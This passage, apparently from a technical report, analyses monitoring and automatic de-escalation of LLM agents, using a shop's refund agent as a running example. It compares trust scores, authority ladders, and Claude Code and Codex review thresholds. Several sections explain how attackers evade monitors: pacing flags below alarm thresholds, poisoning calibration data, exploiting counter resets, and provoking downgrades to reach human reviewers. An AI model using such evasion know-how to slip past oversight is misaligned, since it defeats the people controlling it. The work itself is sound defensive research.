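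Experiments show both mild and severe failures of this kind. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a spam filter calibrated on one collection of legitimate mail to a target of 1% false alarms. It flagged 2.1% of another collection. On AgentDojo, Gao's thresholds for 10% false alarms produced 18.7 to 20% on new tasks, which chance alone would very rarely cause. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports a complete failure in models that classify network traffic. After calibration on one dataset, a short list of candidate labels should have contained the right one 90% of the time. On a second dataset, two models still ranked the right label first in 77 to 78% of cases, but their confidence had dropped below the old threshold, so the lists never contained it. The guarantee provides no certified warning when this happens.

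An operator can prepare by declaring a range of normal behavior instead of a single rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines monitors whose guarantee covers every process that a declared model allows. If the shop accepts any flag rate up to 4% as normal, a flag multiplies the evidence by 5 instead of 10, and the expected delay rises from about 15 steps to 26. The 1% ceiling holds over the whole declared range, but not for behavior outside it.

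The other response is to recalibrate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets thresholds for LLM tool calls and finds that violations under an old threshold increase with the size of the change. It proposes measuring the change on recent traces and recalibrating before violations exceed the allowed rate. Its certificate does not cover tools absent from the calibration data. Xie likewise advises suspending old guarantees after a detected change and rebuilding them. The shop must therefore collect at least 299 acceptable furniture conversations before it can promise a 1% rate again, and the alarm has no guarantee until then.

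Dependence between runs causes a less visible problem. If one faulty batch of kettles leads to hundreds of similar complaints, the conversations are not independent evidence about normal behavior. If 299 calibration runs consist of about 30 groups of near-copies, they provide about as much information as 30 independent runs, which can support a false alarm rate of about 10% but not 1%. Sampling from many weeks and products reduces this dependence. Chen and colleagues replace independence with exchangeability, which requires only that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. This allows some dependence but still rules out change over time. Xie doubts that deployed agents meet even this condition, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback.

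Bad runs are also too rare to measure detection well. The false alarm threshold can be set using only acceptable runs, but the detection rate has to be measured on bad ones. If a monitor catches 7 of 10 bad runs, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Rare categories are difficult for the same reason: *Beyond Aggregate Risk* had to pool credentials with other high-risk arguments because there were too few credentials to certify separately at a 1% rate.

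If the operator misjudges how often a diverged agent draws flags, the monitor can fail to detect it, though the false alarm guarantee still holds. For example, if the agent draws flags on 5% of steps instead of the assumed 20%, the evidence shrinks on average. The operator can instead keep three totals, for rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 100. An average of fair games is also a fair game, so the 1% ceiling on false alarms still holds. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm comes about four steps later than it would with the 20% total alone. If the true rate is 5%, the monitor now raises an alarm, but only after about 350 steps.

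An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Causing one flagged step in every 13 never sets off the alarm on the single total, because twelve clean steps cancel one flag. Over 1,300 steps, the attacker gets 100 flagged steps, while a normal agent would average 26. Resetting the total to 1 doesn't help. The three totals would catch this pattern after roughly 130 steps, but the attacker could then lower the flag rate to 3%, at which all three shrink on average.

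The attacker may also target the calibration set, a threat that *ConformalGuard*'s guarantee does not cover. With 299 runs, the threshold is the highest peak among them, so one planted conversation with a very high score, accepted as normal, can raise it enough to hide later attacks. With 1,000 runs, the attacker would need five such conversations. People can review the highest-scoring calibration runs before the shop uses them, which takes little time because there are few. But reviewing old runs does not stop an attacker who stays close to normal behavior, so there the shop has to rely on hard limits, such as the cap of 300 euros per customer in 30 days, which bound the loss whether or not an alarm sounds.

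## Reducing the agent's authority automatically

De-escalation limits what the agent may do afterwards, while blocking a call stops only one action. A mistaken alarm that triggers de-escalation therefore keeps harming the shop until the agent gets its authority back. Whether software can safely de-escalate an agent on its own depends on the quality of the score, how much authority is removed, how many conversations are affected, and how easily a person can restore that authority.

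### A ladder for the refund agent

An authority ladder is a fixed series of levels, each permitting less than the one above. The amounts here are examples:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence that moves it to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Full authority | refund up to 200 euros by itself | none, a person grants this level |
| Lower limits | refund up to 50 euros by itself, while staff handle larger refunds | a calibrated drift alarm, such as a rise in refunds from 5% to 9% of conversations |
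| Approval per refund | request refunds, each of which waits for an employee | repeated blocked attempts to break a hard rule |
| Drafts only | read orders and propose refunds, which an employee enters in a separate system | an improper refund that the shop has actually paid |
| Stopped | nothing | a trace that disagrees with the payment provider's statement |

The lower levels require stronger evidence because a mistake there does more harm. A drift alarm is statistical and may be false, so it should only reduce the amounts. A blocked attempt is definite, although no money moved. An improper payment shows a gap in the enforcement as well as a fault in the agent, so the agent should have no working refund tool until somebody finds the gap. If the trace is wrong, the shop can't tell whether any limits hold, so the agent has to stop.

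The shop has 10,000 conversations a day and pays refunds in 5% of them, which makes 500 refunds a day. If an employee needs two minutes to approve each one, "approval per refund" takes about 17 hours of staff time a day. If a fifth of refunds exceed 50 euros and only those need approval, "lower limits" takes a little over three hours.

The operator also has to decide which conversations a downgrade applies to. At 10,000 conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 1% per conversation means about 100 false alarms a day. If each one lowered the agent's authority in every conversation, the agent would hardly ever have full authority. If each one only sent its own conversation to an employee for a five-minute review, the false alarms would take about eight hours of work a day. An alarm about one conversation should therefore affect only that conversation, and the authority level for all conversations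 should change only on evidence from many of them.

### Software lowers the level and a person raises it

In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose a set of authority levels they call a trust gradient. At the lowest level, "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and at "full", it acts freely and is audited afterwards. Each skill has its own level, so the shop could drop refunds to "shadow" and let the agent keep reading orders at "full".

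A simple deterministic program may lower a skill's level after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it. This makes sense because an unnecessary downgrade wastes staff time, while an unjustified upgrade can lose money that the shop never gets back. The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves open how ordinary successes and failures should change a level.

The agent must also be unable to change its own level. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, the software rejects any change to the trust level that comes from an LLM agent, and the enforcement point reads the level from a verified version of the file. Claude Code has similar protections for its permission modes, which range from asking about nearly every action to asking about almost none. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking Claude in the chat to change the mode does not work. A settings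 file inside a project also can't start a terminal session in either of the two most permissive modes, so downloading someone else's project doesn't give the agent more authority that way. Rules that forbid a tool apply in every mode. For the shop, an email claiming to come from a manager should therefore never restore the agent's authority, and the cap of 300 euros per customer should hold at every level.

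### Handing over to something simpler

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which addresses a similar problem with complex controllers for aircraft and machinery. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. Decision logic checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from its current state, and hands over control before the system reaches a state where it couldn't. Safety then depends on the simple controller and the decision logic, so engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is correct.

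An agent can benefit from this arrangement if its fallback is much simpler than the agent and takes over early enough. The fallback could be an ordinary program that tells the customer an employee will reply, then puts the conversation in a queue. A second LLM with stricter instructions would be too complex. The program can handle any state before the payment, but it has to take over before the payment is made because it can't recover the money afterwards.

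The fallback also has to work when the shop needs it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, replace an LLM's reasoning on repeated tasks with scripts and keep the reasoning version as the fallback. A script goes live only if a test confirms that the fallback still runs with its model, instructions and tools. A person has to approve each transfer of work to a script, but withdrawing work from a script needs no authorization. The fallback also handles unusual cases every day, so faults in it show up early. The shop could similarly send a few refunds to employees every day, even when the agent is working well.

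In automated driving, stopping safely can require further action. A car in the fast lane of a motorway, for example, may have to drive to the shoulder first. The standard SAE J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. At automation level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it, and at level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Returning control to an employee is like level 3, and it fails if nobody is working. The refund agent therefore needs a fallback that is safe without an employee, such as holding the refund and telling the customer when to expect a reply.

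### An agent halfway through a refund

The right fallback depends on how far the refund has gone:

| Point reached | Problem if the agent just stops | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the order | the customer waits without an answer | a program sends a holding message and queues the conversation |
| The customer has agreed to the refund | the agreement may expire unused | an employee receives the agreement with the order and decides |
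| The agent has sent the refund, but the provider has not replied | a retry could pay twice, and giving up could leave the customer unpaid | a program asks the provider about that request, and the shop issues no new refund until it gets an answer |
| The provider has paid, but the customer has no email | the customer may ask for the money again | a program sends the receipt from a template |

Stopping a trading agent in the middle of a trade can leave the bank's position unhedged. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from the bank Barclays, gives this example and proposes four levels of containment instead of an immediate stop. The first adds logging and human checkpoints. The second lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans until a person has reviewed them. The third removes some tools or makes them read-only, and the fourth moves the agent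 to a simulated environment where its tools return realistic replies but change nothing. If the agent has delegated work to other agents, MI9 may have to restrict those too, because they could otherwise continue the same task.

The shop can reasonably let the agent finish its current task after a drift alarm, but doing so is dangerous if a customer's message has taken control of the agent, because the current task may be the improper refund. Having an ordinary program complete the remaining steps is safer. If the shop used simulated replies, it would have to hold the agent's messages as well as its refunds, so that the customer isn't told a refund was paid when it wasn't.

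MI9 treats drift as a risk factor instead of a violation. For example, when a trading agent's positions keep deviating from their usual sizes, it limits their size until a person has reviewed the change. This is the same response as "lower limits" on the refund ladder.

MI9's evaluation provides little evidence on whether containment works. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,033 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. The 99.81% detection rate therefore describes model-written logs rather than MI9's rules running on a live agent. The reported "false positive rate" divides false alarms by the number of detections, so it doesn't measure how often a well-behaved agent would lose authority. Without a live agent, the test also can't show whether a restricted agent finishes its work safely, retries the blocked action or finds a way around the restriction. MI9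 offers a useful set of options for a containment ladder, but there is no evidence yet on when to choose each one.

### How false alarms wear down a trust score

A ladder needs a rule that turns evidence into a level. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe an authorization system that gives each agent a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and changes after every outcome:

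normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

Each normal outcome raises the agent's score by 1% of the difference between the score and 1, and each anomaly lowers the score by 30%. Three anomalies in a row therefore lower a score of 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses its permission to write data after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third.

An agent's trust score falls much faster than it recovers. Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a new agent loses that permission after a single anomaly. It then needs 79 normal outcomes to get from 0.56 back to 0.8, which would take the refund agent about 16 conversations at five calls each.

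Suppose the agent always behaves well, but the monitor wrongly labels a fraction *f* of its outcomes as anomalies. If its average score is *t*, the average after the next outcome is

(1 − f)(0.99t + 0.01) + f × 0.7t.

In the long run the average stops changing. Setting this expression equal to *t* and solving gives

t = 0.01(1 − f) / (0.01(1 − f) + 0.3f).

The average conceals large swings. After any anomaly, the score is at most 0.7, and it takes at least 41 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. The agent can therefore send money only if its last 41 outcomes were all normal, which limits how often it has that permission:

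| False anomaly rate per outcome | Long-run average score | Share of time with a score of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | at most 96% |
| 1% | 0.77 | at most 66% |
| 3% | 0.52 | at most 29% |
| 5% | 0.39 | at most 12% |

These figures assume independent errors and ignore the cutoff that removes all permissions. Including the cutoff would make the results worse. False alarms alone can take away a compliant agent's authority, and at a false alarm rate of 1% per call, the agent would be unable to issue refunds at least a third of the time.

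AgentCap also counts its own refusals as anomalies, so one labelling error can lead to the agent losing all its authority. After one false anomaly, the score is 0.56. If the agent then attempts a legitimate refund, AgentCap refuses it because the score is too low, and the refusal lowers the score to 0.39. A retry lowers it to 0.27, and the agent loses all its authority. The simplest fix is to ignore refusals caused only by the low score.

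Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations. The agent lost all its permissions after 1 to 10 anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial went through. These trials confirm that repeated anomalies lead to containment, but they don't show what repeated false alarms do to a well-behaved agent. On AgentDojo, the full AgentCap system cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero and barely changed how many tasks the model completed under attack. But AgentCap also checks where the arguments of each call came from, so it is unclear how much the trust score contributed.

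### A milder penalty

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, calculate trust from two running counts. A passed check adds 1 to the successes, a failed check adds a penalty ω to the failures, and older evidence gradually fades. Trust is the share of successes in the total. For an agent that passes a share ρ of its checks, it settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With a triple penalty for failures (ω = 3), an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a trust of 0.75. False anomaly rates of 1%, 3% and 5% would leave an innocent agent with average trust of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the AgentCap formula by 0.01 gives the same expression with ω = 30, so AgentCap penalizes failures ten times as heavily.

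Nipu and colleagues keep separate scores for five kinds of trust in an agent, including how reliable its statements are and how well it complies with its role. A low score in one lowers the combined score, so an agent can't make up for false statements by being cooperative. They simulated an agent that stayed cooperative while its factual reliability dropped from about 90% to 30%. The controller withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average, and within two steps in half of the runs.

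That speed is partly a cause for concern. With the simulation's settings, two failed checks can only lower one score from 0.75 to about 0.68, and the controller withdrew the permission at a combined score of 0.55. The combined score must often have been close to 0.55 while the agent was still honest. An honest agent could therefore lose the permission through ordinary bad luck, but the paper does not report how often this happens.

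### Approvals from before the downgrade

Lowering the agent's authority level doesn't by itself stop actions that the agent already had permission for. Suppose the enforcement point approves a refund of 150 euros at 14:00, and the request waits in a payment queue. At 14:02 a drift alarm lowers the agent's limit to 50 euros. If the payment software treats everything in its queue as approved, it still pays the 150 euros.

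*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses authority epochs to stop an agent from acting on an approval it got before its authority changed. An epoch is a version number that goes up by one whenever the agent's authority changes, and each approval records the number current when it was granted. In the paper's example, an agent gets approval for a trade in epoch 41, and its trading limit then shrinks, which starts epoch 42. Just before the trade, the enforcement point compares the two numbers, rejects the old approval and requires a new one under the current limit.

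A refund of 20 euros from epoch 41 also has to go through authorization again, even though the new limit allows it. This adds one check, but a wrong payment would be worse. As with the shop's other checks, nothing may change between the comparison and the payment. AgentCap instead limits the problem with a permission to send money that expires after 30 seconds and covers one call, and a gateway that checks for revocation before it forwards the call.

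Shajari's system can also reduce an agent's authority when the agent hasn't changed. It checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. If the shop tested its agent on kitchen appliances and then starts selling furniture, the old test results remain valid but no longer justify the same refund limit. New evidence can never raise the agent's authority above the ceiling the shop has declared.

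In experiments with a simulated broker, authority shrank and recovered with the evidence, and the gateway rejected outdated approvals. The experiments did not test whether reducing an agent's authority in response to its behavior prevents harm, which the refund ladder relies on.

### When coding agents return control to a person

Two widely used coding agents already apply numeric rules of this kind. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the rule for returning to manual approval, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version. OpenAI's Codex uses a second agent to review actions that go beyond its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents the rule, and *Auto-review of agent actions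 without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| Response | a person approves each action; without a user present, the process ends | the current turn ends |
| Harmless actions | blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
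| Overeager actions | missed 17% of 52 real cases | missed 9.7% of synthetic cases |

A single false block does little damage, because the agent is told the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex recovered without human help after more than half of denials. The system reduces the agent's authority only when blocks accumulate.

At a false block rate of 0.4%, a compliant agent would need 5,000 calls on average to collect 20 false blocks. False blocks probably cluster, since an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar. If half of the attempts after a false block were also falsely blocked, a run of three would begin at about one call in 1,000, compared with about one in 16 million if errors were independent.

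The rule performs very differently when the classifier is poor. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, using requests that varied in how clearly they stated the user's wishes and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. At that false-block rate, an agent taking only acceptable actions would reach 20 blocks after about 100 calls. The test covered only 253 actions and was designed around difficult cases, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure for everyday use. But an operator can't copy the "3 in a row or 20 in total" rule without measuring false blocks on its own tasks.

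Counting rules also have gaps. Any approved review resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, so an agent with one denial in every six reviews never reaches three in a row. It also never has more than nine in 50, so it can continue indefinitely. Claude Code's session-wide limit would stop it at the twentieth block, but would also eventually stop a well-behaved agent in a very long session. A refund agent could use both kinds of limit, with a person reviewing and resetting the total once a day.

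The two products also differ in how a person restores authority. According to Arantic's *auto mode*, a set of third-party notes, approving the next action in Claude Code also resumes auto mode, so one click both accepts that action and lets the agent act alone again. In Codex, a person can approve one retry of one denied action. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry. The shop should likewise keep approving a refund separate from raising the agent's level.

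### Restoring authority without oscillation

If software can both lower and raise an agent's authority level, the agent may switch back and forth between levels. Nipu and colleagues' controller recalculates permissions at every step, so an agent whose trust hovers around a threshold can repeatedly lose and regain access to the same tool. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that fast feedback loops can react to noise in this way.

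Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, rule out such swings by letting the automatic controller only tighten restrictions or stop the agent, so an attacker can't trick the controller into relaxing a limit. But unless someone restores authority, false alarms would eventually stop every agent. If the shop had one false drift alarm every ten days and each lowered the refund agent's authority by one level, the agent would stop after about 40 days. The paper includes no quantitative test of the controller.

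Requiring a person to raise the agent's authority level slows the oscillation but doesn't remove its cause. While employees approve every refund, improper ones don't get paid, so the payment record looks clean whether or not the agent has improved. If it hasn't, and a manager restores full authority because of that record, the fault will recur and trigger the alarm again. The agent's proposals before anyone corrects them are better evidence. At 500 refunds a day, the shop needs less than a day to collect the 299 error-free proposals that would support an error rate below 1%. The shop can then raise the agent's authority one level at a time, keeping it at each level for a minimum period.

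Separate thresholds for losing and regaining authority also help by preventing rapid switching, but they make each false alarm last longer. With AgentCap's numbers, an agent that loses a permission below 0.8 and regains it only at 0.9 would need 148 normal outcomes to regain it after a drop to 0.56, instead of 79 if it regained it at 0.8.

Downgrading an agent can also distort the score used to decide whether to upgrade it. An agent that has to wait for approval makes a different mix of calls, so it may keep diverging from a reference distribution measured at full authority. Each level therefore needs its own reference distribution. Marín and Chaudhary describe a related loop in which strict thresholds cause more blocks, the system records the blocks as anomalies, and the thresholds become stricter still. To break the loop, people have to label a sample of the blocked actions so that the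 monitor doesn't count its wrongful blocks as anomalies.

### Attackers who provoke a downgrade

An attacker can use de-escalation to shut down the service. If one AgentCap score covered all the shop's conversations, a customer who manipulated the agent into attempting three forbidden calls could stop it from issuing refunds to anyone. The enforcement point would block the calls, so the attacker would gain no money, but honest customers would have to wait for their refunds.

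Limiting the downgrade to the attacker's conversation solves most of this. Before lowering the level everywhere, the shop can require alarms from several unrelated customers, counting each customer only once. An attacker with many accounts could still reach that number, so the automatic response should stop at a level where honest customers can still get their refunds, such as "lower limits" on the ladder above. A person can then decide whether to go further. This cap should not apply when there is proof that the shop has paid improper refunds or that the trace is wrong, because continuing would then be the greater risk.

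If the downgrade to human approval switches off the automatic check, some attackers may provoke three blocks on purpose because they expect people to be easier to fool than the software. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The automatic checks should therefore keep running at every level, so that a refund needs approval from both the monitor and the employee.

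### Approval fatigue

Even then, the employee's review may add very little protection. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through in Anthropic's study, people caught only 6. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People also rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If five employees share the shop's 500 refund approvals equally, each of them passes the fiftieth prompt halfway through the day.

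The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no code or money of their own at stake. An employee checking a refund against an order record also has an easier task than a tester reading an unfamiliar command. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of real permission prompts, which suggests that many approvals are habit. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people seem to review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

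This favors "lower limits" over "approval per refund" as the first response to an alarm. With lower limits, employees review about 100 larger refunds a day instead of 500, and the software handles the small ones within a tighter cap. Each request should show the order, the customer's agreement and the reason for the alarm, because employees can't check a request that shows only an amount and a button.

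Weber and Taneja propose monitoring the reviewers too, by recording how long they take, how often they reject and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers approve in seconds, never look at the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the system suspends unattended admission of new scripts for that kind of task. The shop can test its reviewers more directly by planting a few improper refunds that the payment software will never execute. If reviewers approve most of them, "approval per refund" offers little protection, so an alarm that requires more than lower limits should move the agent straight to "drafts only".

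## Testing the monitor before and after deployment

A monitor that can lower the refund agent's limits needs testing as much as the agent does. The shop can test it in four stages, and only the last affects customers:

| Stage | What the shop does | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | runs the monitor on recorded conversations | whether the verdicts on known cases are right | how the agent responds to a block |
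| Injection | plants known violations | how often the monitor misses each kind | whether it catches kinds nobody planted |
| Shadow mode | runs the monitor on live conversations without letting it act | how often it fires on current traffic | what a downgrade does |
| Limited enforcement | enables one downgrade for a small share of conversations | how the agent, customers and staff cope | how it handles rare cases |

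### Replaying old runs and planting violations

Replay works well for checking a rule change. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends running the new rules on frozen cases and listing every verdict that changes. If the shop lowers the refund limit from 200 to 150 euros, the list should contain only refunds between those amounts.

A recording can't show what the agent would have done if the monitor had blocked an action. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) partly solves this by replaying part of a run from the record and executing the rest live. The shop could replay a conversation up to an improper refund, block the refund, and let the current agent respond. On six recorded failures, the paper's tests failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code every time. But the benchmark used simulated models, so it doesn't show how well the method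 works with a real LLM.

The shop can test detection by deleting the confirmation from an accepted trace or swapping the order number. Running every rule once is not enough, because a set of test conversations can trigger every clause of the refund envelope without containing a violation. Similarly, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) plants faults in the specifications of agent systems, counts how many a test suite reveals, and finds that suites with high coverage can still miss many.

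The shop can also disable a rule and confirm that the violation it should catch now gets through. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, did this with a program that searches a production system's output for plausible text that hides an internal error. For each of six known incidents, the program stopped raising an alarm once Wu disabled the relevant detector. Wu had reason to test the detectors, because 67 checks in the same system had once run for months without doing anything.

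Planting a fault in a live tool is less predictable than editing a trace, because the agent decides what happens next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,191 tests with faulty tool results, such as a booking tool that reports success without changing the reservation. An agent might reread the reservation before telling the customer it had changed, or only afterwards, or never. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and received evidence against it, but in 27 of those the evidence came only after the agent had first used it.

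The shop therefore has to check each trace to see whether the planted fault led to a violation. If the agent still asks for confirmation despite a pushy customer, there is no violation to detect, so the lack of an alert counts as neither a success nor a miss.

### How many planted violations are enough

The sample size calculation is the same as for runs without a hard violation. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300 independent planted violations, the shop can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With one miss, the shop needs 473 planted violations to support the same claim, and with two misses it needs 628.

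The result applies only to the kind of violation planted. Catching 300 unconfirmed refunds is no evidence that the monitor would catch a refund of the wrong order, which needs its own 300 tests. The tests must also differ in ways that could affect the verdict. If 300 copies of the kettle trace differ only in the customer's name, a deterministic rule treats them all the same, so they amount to one test. Traces with two orders in one chat, or with a confirmation that the customer later withdraws, would be more useful.

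Wu's program caught all six known incidents, but by the same calculation this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. Wu had also derived the program's rules from incidents like these. The program caught none of the four cases for which no rule existed.

### Shadow mode and the first real downgrade

In shadow mode, the monitor records the alarms it would have raised. On the first production run of Wu's program, a rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field, causing a false alarm that would have recurred daily. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the program raised no alarms in the next 26 days. Before reading the shadow data, Wu had set the conditions for switching the program on, which left less room to explain away bad results.

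Preparations for taking the program out of shadow mode revealed that it never loaded the file with that setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode after Wu changed the setting. Even after that was fixed, the program added its verdicts too late to affect any score on the first day, although the report was labeled as if they had. The program then raised no alarms in 12 observed days. Wu reports its live precision as undefined rather than 100%, because precision is the share of alarms that are correct and there were no alarms.

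One week of shadow mode would cover 70,000 of the shop's conversations, which is plenty for measuring false alarms. Detection is much harder to measure this way. If the monitor misses 3 bad conversations a day out of 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that raised no alarm will find 0.3 of them on average. The detection rate therefore has to be measured mainly with planted violations.

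Rules that count past events can cause trouble as soon as an operator enables them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway where a new limit also counts earlier usage in the current period, so it can block requests immediately. If the shop enabled its 300-euro budget without a trial, the monitor would refuse the next refund for every customer who had already received that much in refunds over the past 30 days.

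*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a rollout in which every changed policy goes through offline tests, human review, shadow mode and limited enforcement. The shop could start with "lower limits" in 5% of conversations and leave the other downgrades off. If it enabled two at once and customers began to wait longer, it couldn't tell which one caused the delay. It should also set off a test alarm and then attempt a 150-euro refund on a test account. If the refund goes through, the alarm isn't reaching the enforcement point.

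### Whether the alarm comes in time

A detection rate counts an alarm after the payment the same as one before it. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, propose two measures of timing. Let s_r be the first step at which the agent does something wrong, and s_d the step of the first alarm. The early intervention rate is the share of detected bad runs in which

s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3,

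and the intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r over the detected bad runs.

Suppose the agent attempts an unconfirmed refund at step 4 in each of four runs, and the monitor raises its alarm at steps 2, 4, 6 and 9 respectively. The first two alarms are in time, so the early intervention rate is 0.5. The gaps between attempt and alarm are −2, 0, 2 and 5 steps, which average 1.25. The average can be misleading, because an alarm five steps early and another five steps late have an average gap of zero.

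Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 runs in which a coding agent did something harmful and 108 matching harmless runs. The last column multiplies the detection rate by the early intervention rate:

| Monitor | Bad runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap | Bad runs detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 20% |
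| 23 categories of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 85% |
| Patterns first, judge if uncertain | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 30% |

The text patterns detected most bad runs, but on average they fired five steps before anything went wrong. Raising the alarm at a random step would have given an early intervention rate of 0.24, about the same as theirs.

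Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight is too strong for rules about tool calls. A pattern that matches suspicious text can fire anywhere in a program, while the rule "no refund without confirmation" fires exactly when the agent attempts an unconfirmed refund. The study also used test runs written by LLMs, which are cleaner than production logs.

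For refunds, a window of three steps is too long, because an alarm one step after the payment counts as early even though the money has gone. The shop should count only alarms at or before the refund attempt. The measure also gives no credit for alarms before the first wrong step, so it would penalize a monitor like Pro2Guard, which tries to predict violations. To tell whether such a monitor's early alarms are warnings or mistakes, testers need to compare them with its alarms on matched harmless runs.

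### Can eight rules catch only eight kinds of attack?

A monitor that works well with one model may fail with another, because models carry out an attacker's instructions in different ways. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on eight models:

| Model | Entropy of attack patterns (bits) | Zhang's upper bound on recall | Attacks caught |
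|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

Entropy measures how varied the attacks are. It is zero if they all follow one pattern and grows as they spread over more patterns. A pattern here is a forbidden call that comes within a few steps of certain other calls.

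Zhang's proof assumes that each rule covers one pattern and that each attack follows one pattern. Then *n* rules cover at most *n* patterns, and they catch the most attacks if those are the commonest:

recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the commonest pattern, p₂ the share for the next, and so on. If attacks were spread evenly over 100 patterns, eight rules could catch at most 8%.

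The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about rules holds only if an operator writes them that narrowly. The rule "Every refund needs the customer's agreement" covers every pattern that ends in an unconfirmed refund, whatever the agent did before. If all 100 patterns ended that way, this rule would catch every attack, although its maximum under the bound would be 1%. The five approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested are similarly broad and caught at least about half of the attacks on every model, though with many false alarms.

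The measurements don't confirm the bound either. The theorem applies to all attacks, but Zhang took the patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the published groups of missed attacks imply that the eight most common patterns cover 41% of them, not 27%. Zhang also derived new rules from Gemini's own attacks, but recall did not improve. The bound would have allowed recall to rise from 6% to 27%, so it can't explain why the new rules failed.

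The drop from 75% to 6% still matters, because the rules stayed the same and only the agent's model changed. Zhang advises collecting at least 50 attacks on each new model to estimate their entropy and predict the monitor's recall. Collecting the attacks is worthwhile, but an operator who has them can measure recall directly by running the monitor on them. If it catches 25 of 50, the true rate is probably between 36% and 64%, which is precise enough to distinguish a monitor that works from one that hardly does. If the missed attacks have little in common, one broad rule about the harmful action is likely to help more than several narrow ones.

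### Who decides which runs were bad

All these rates depend on correct labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares four ways of labelling 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Each of 90 airline and shop tasks was run three times with every combination of two agent models and four safeguard settings. The first method is the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one. The second and third use an LLM judge that reads the conversation, once with the written policy and once without it. The fourth checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred.

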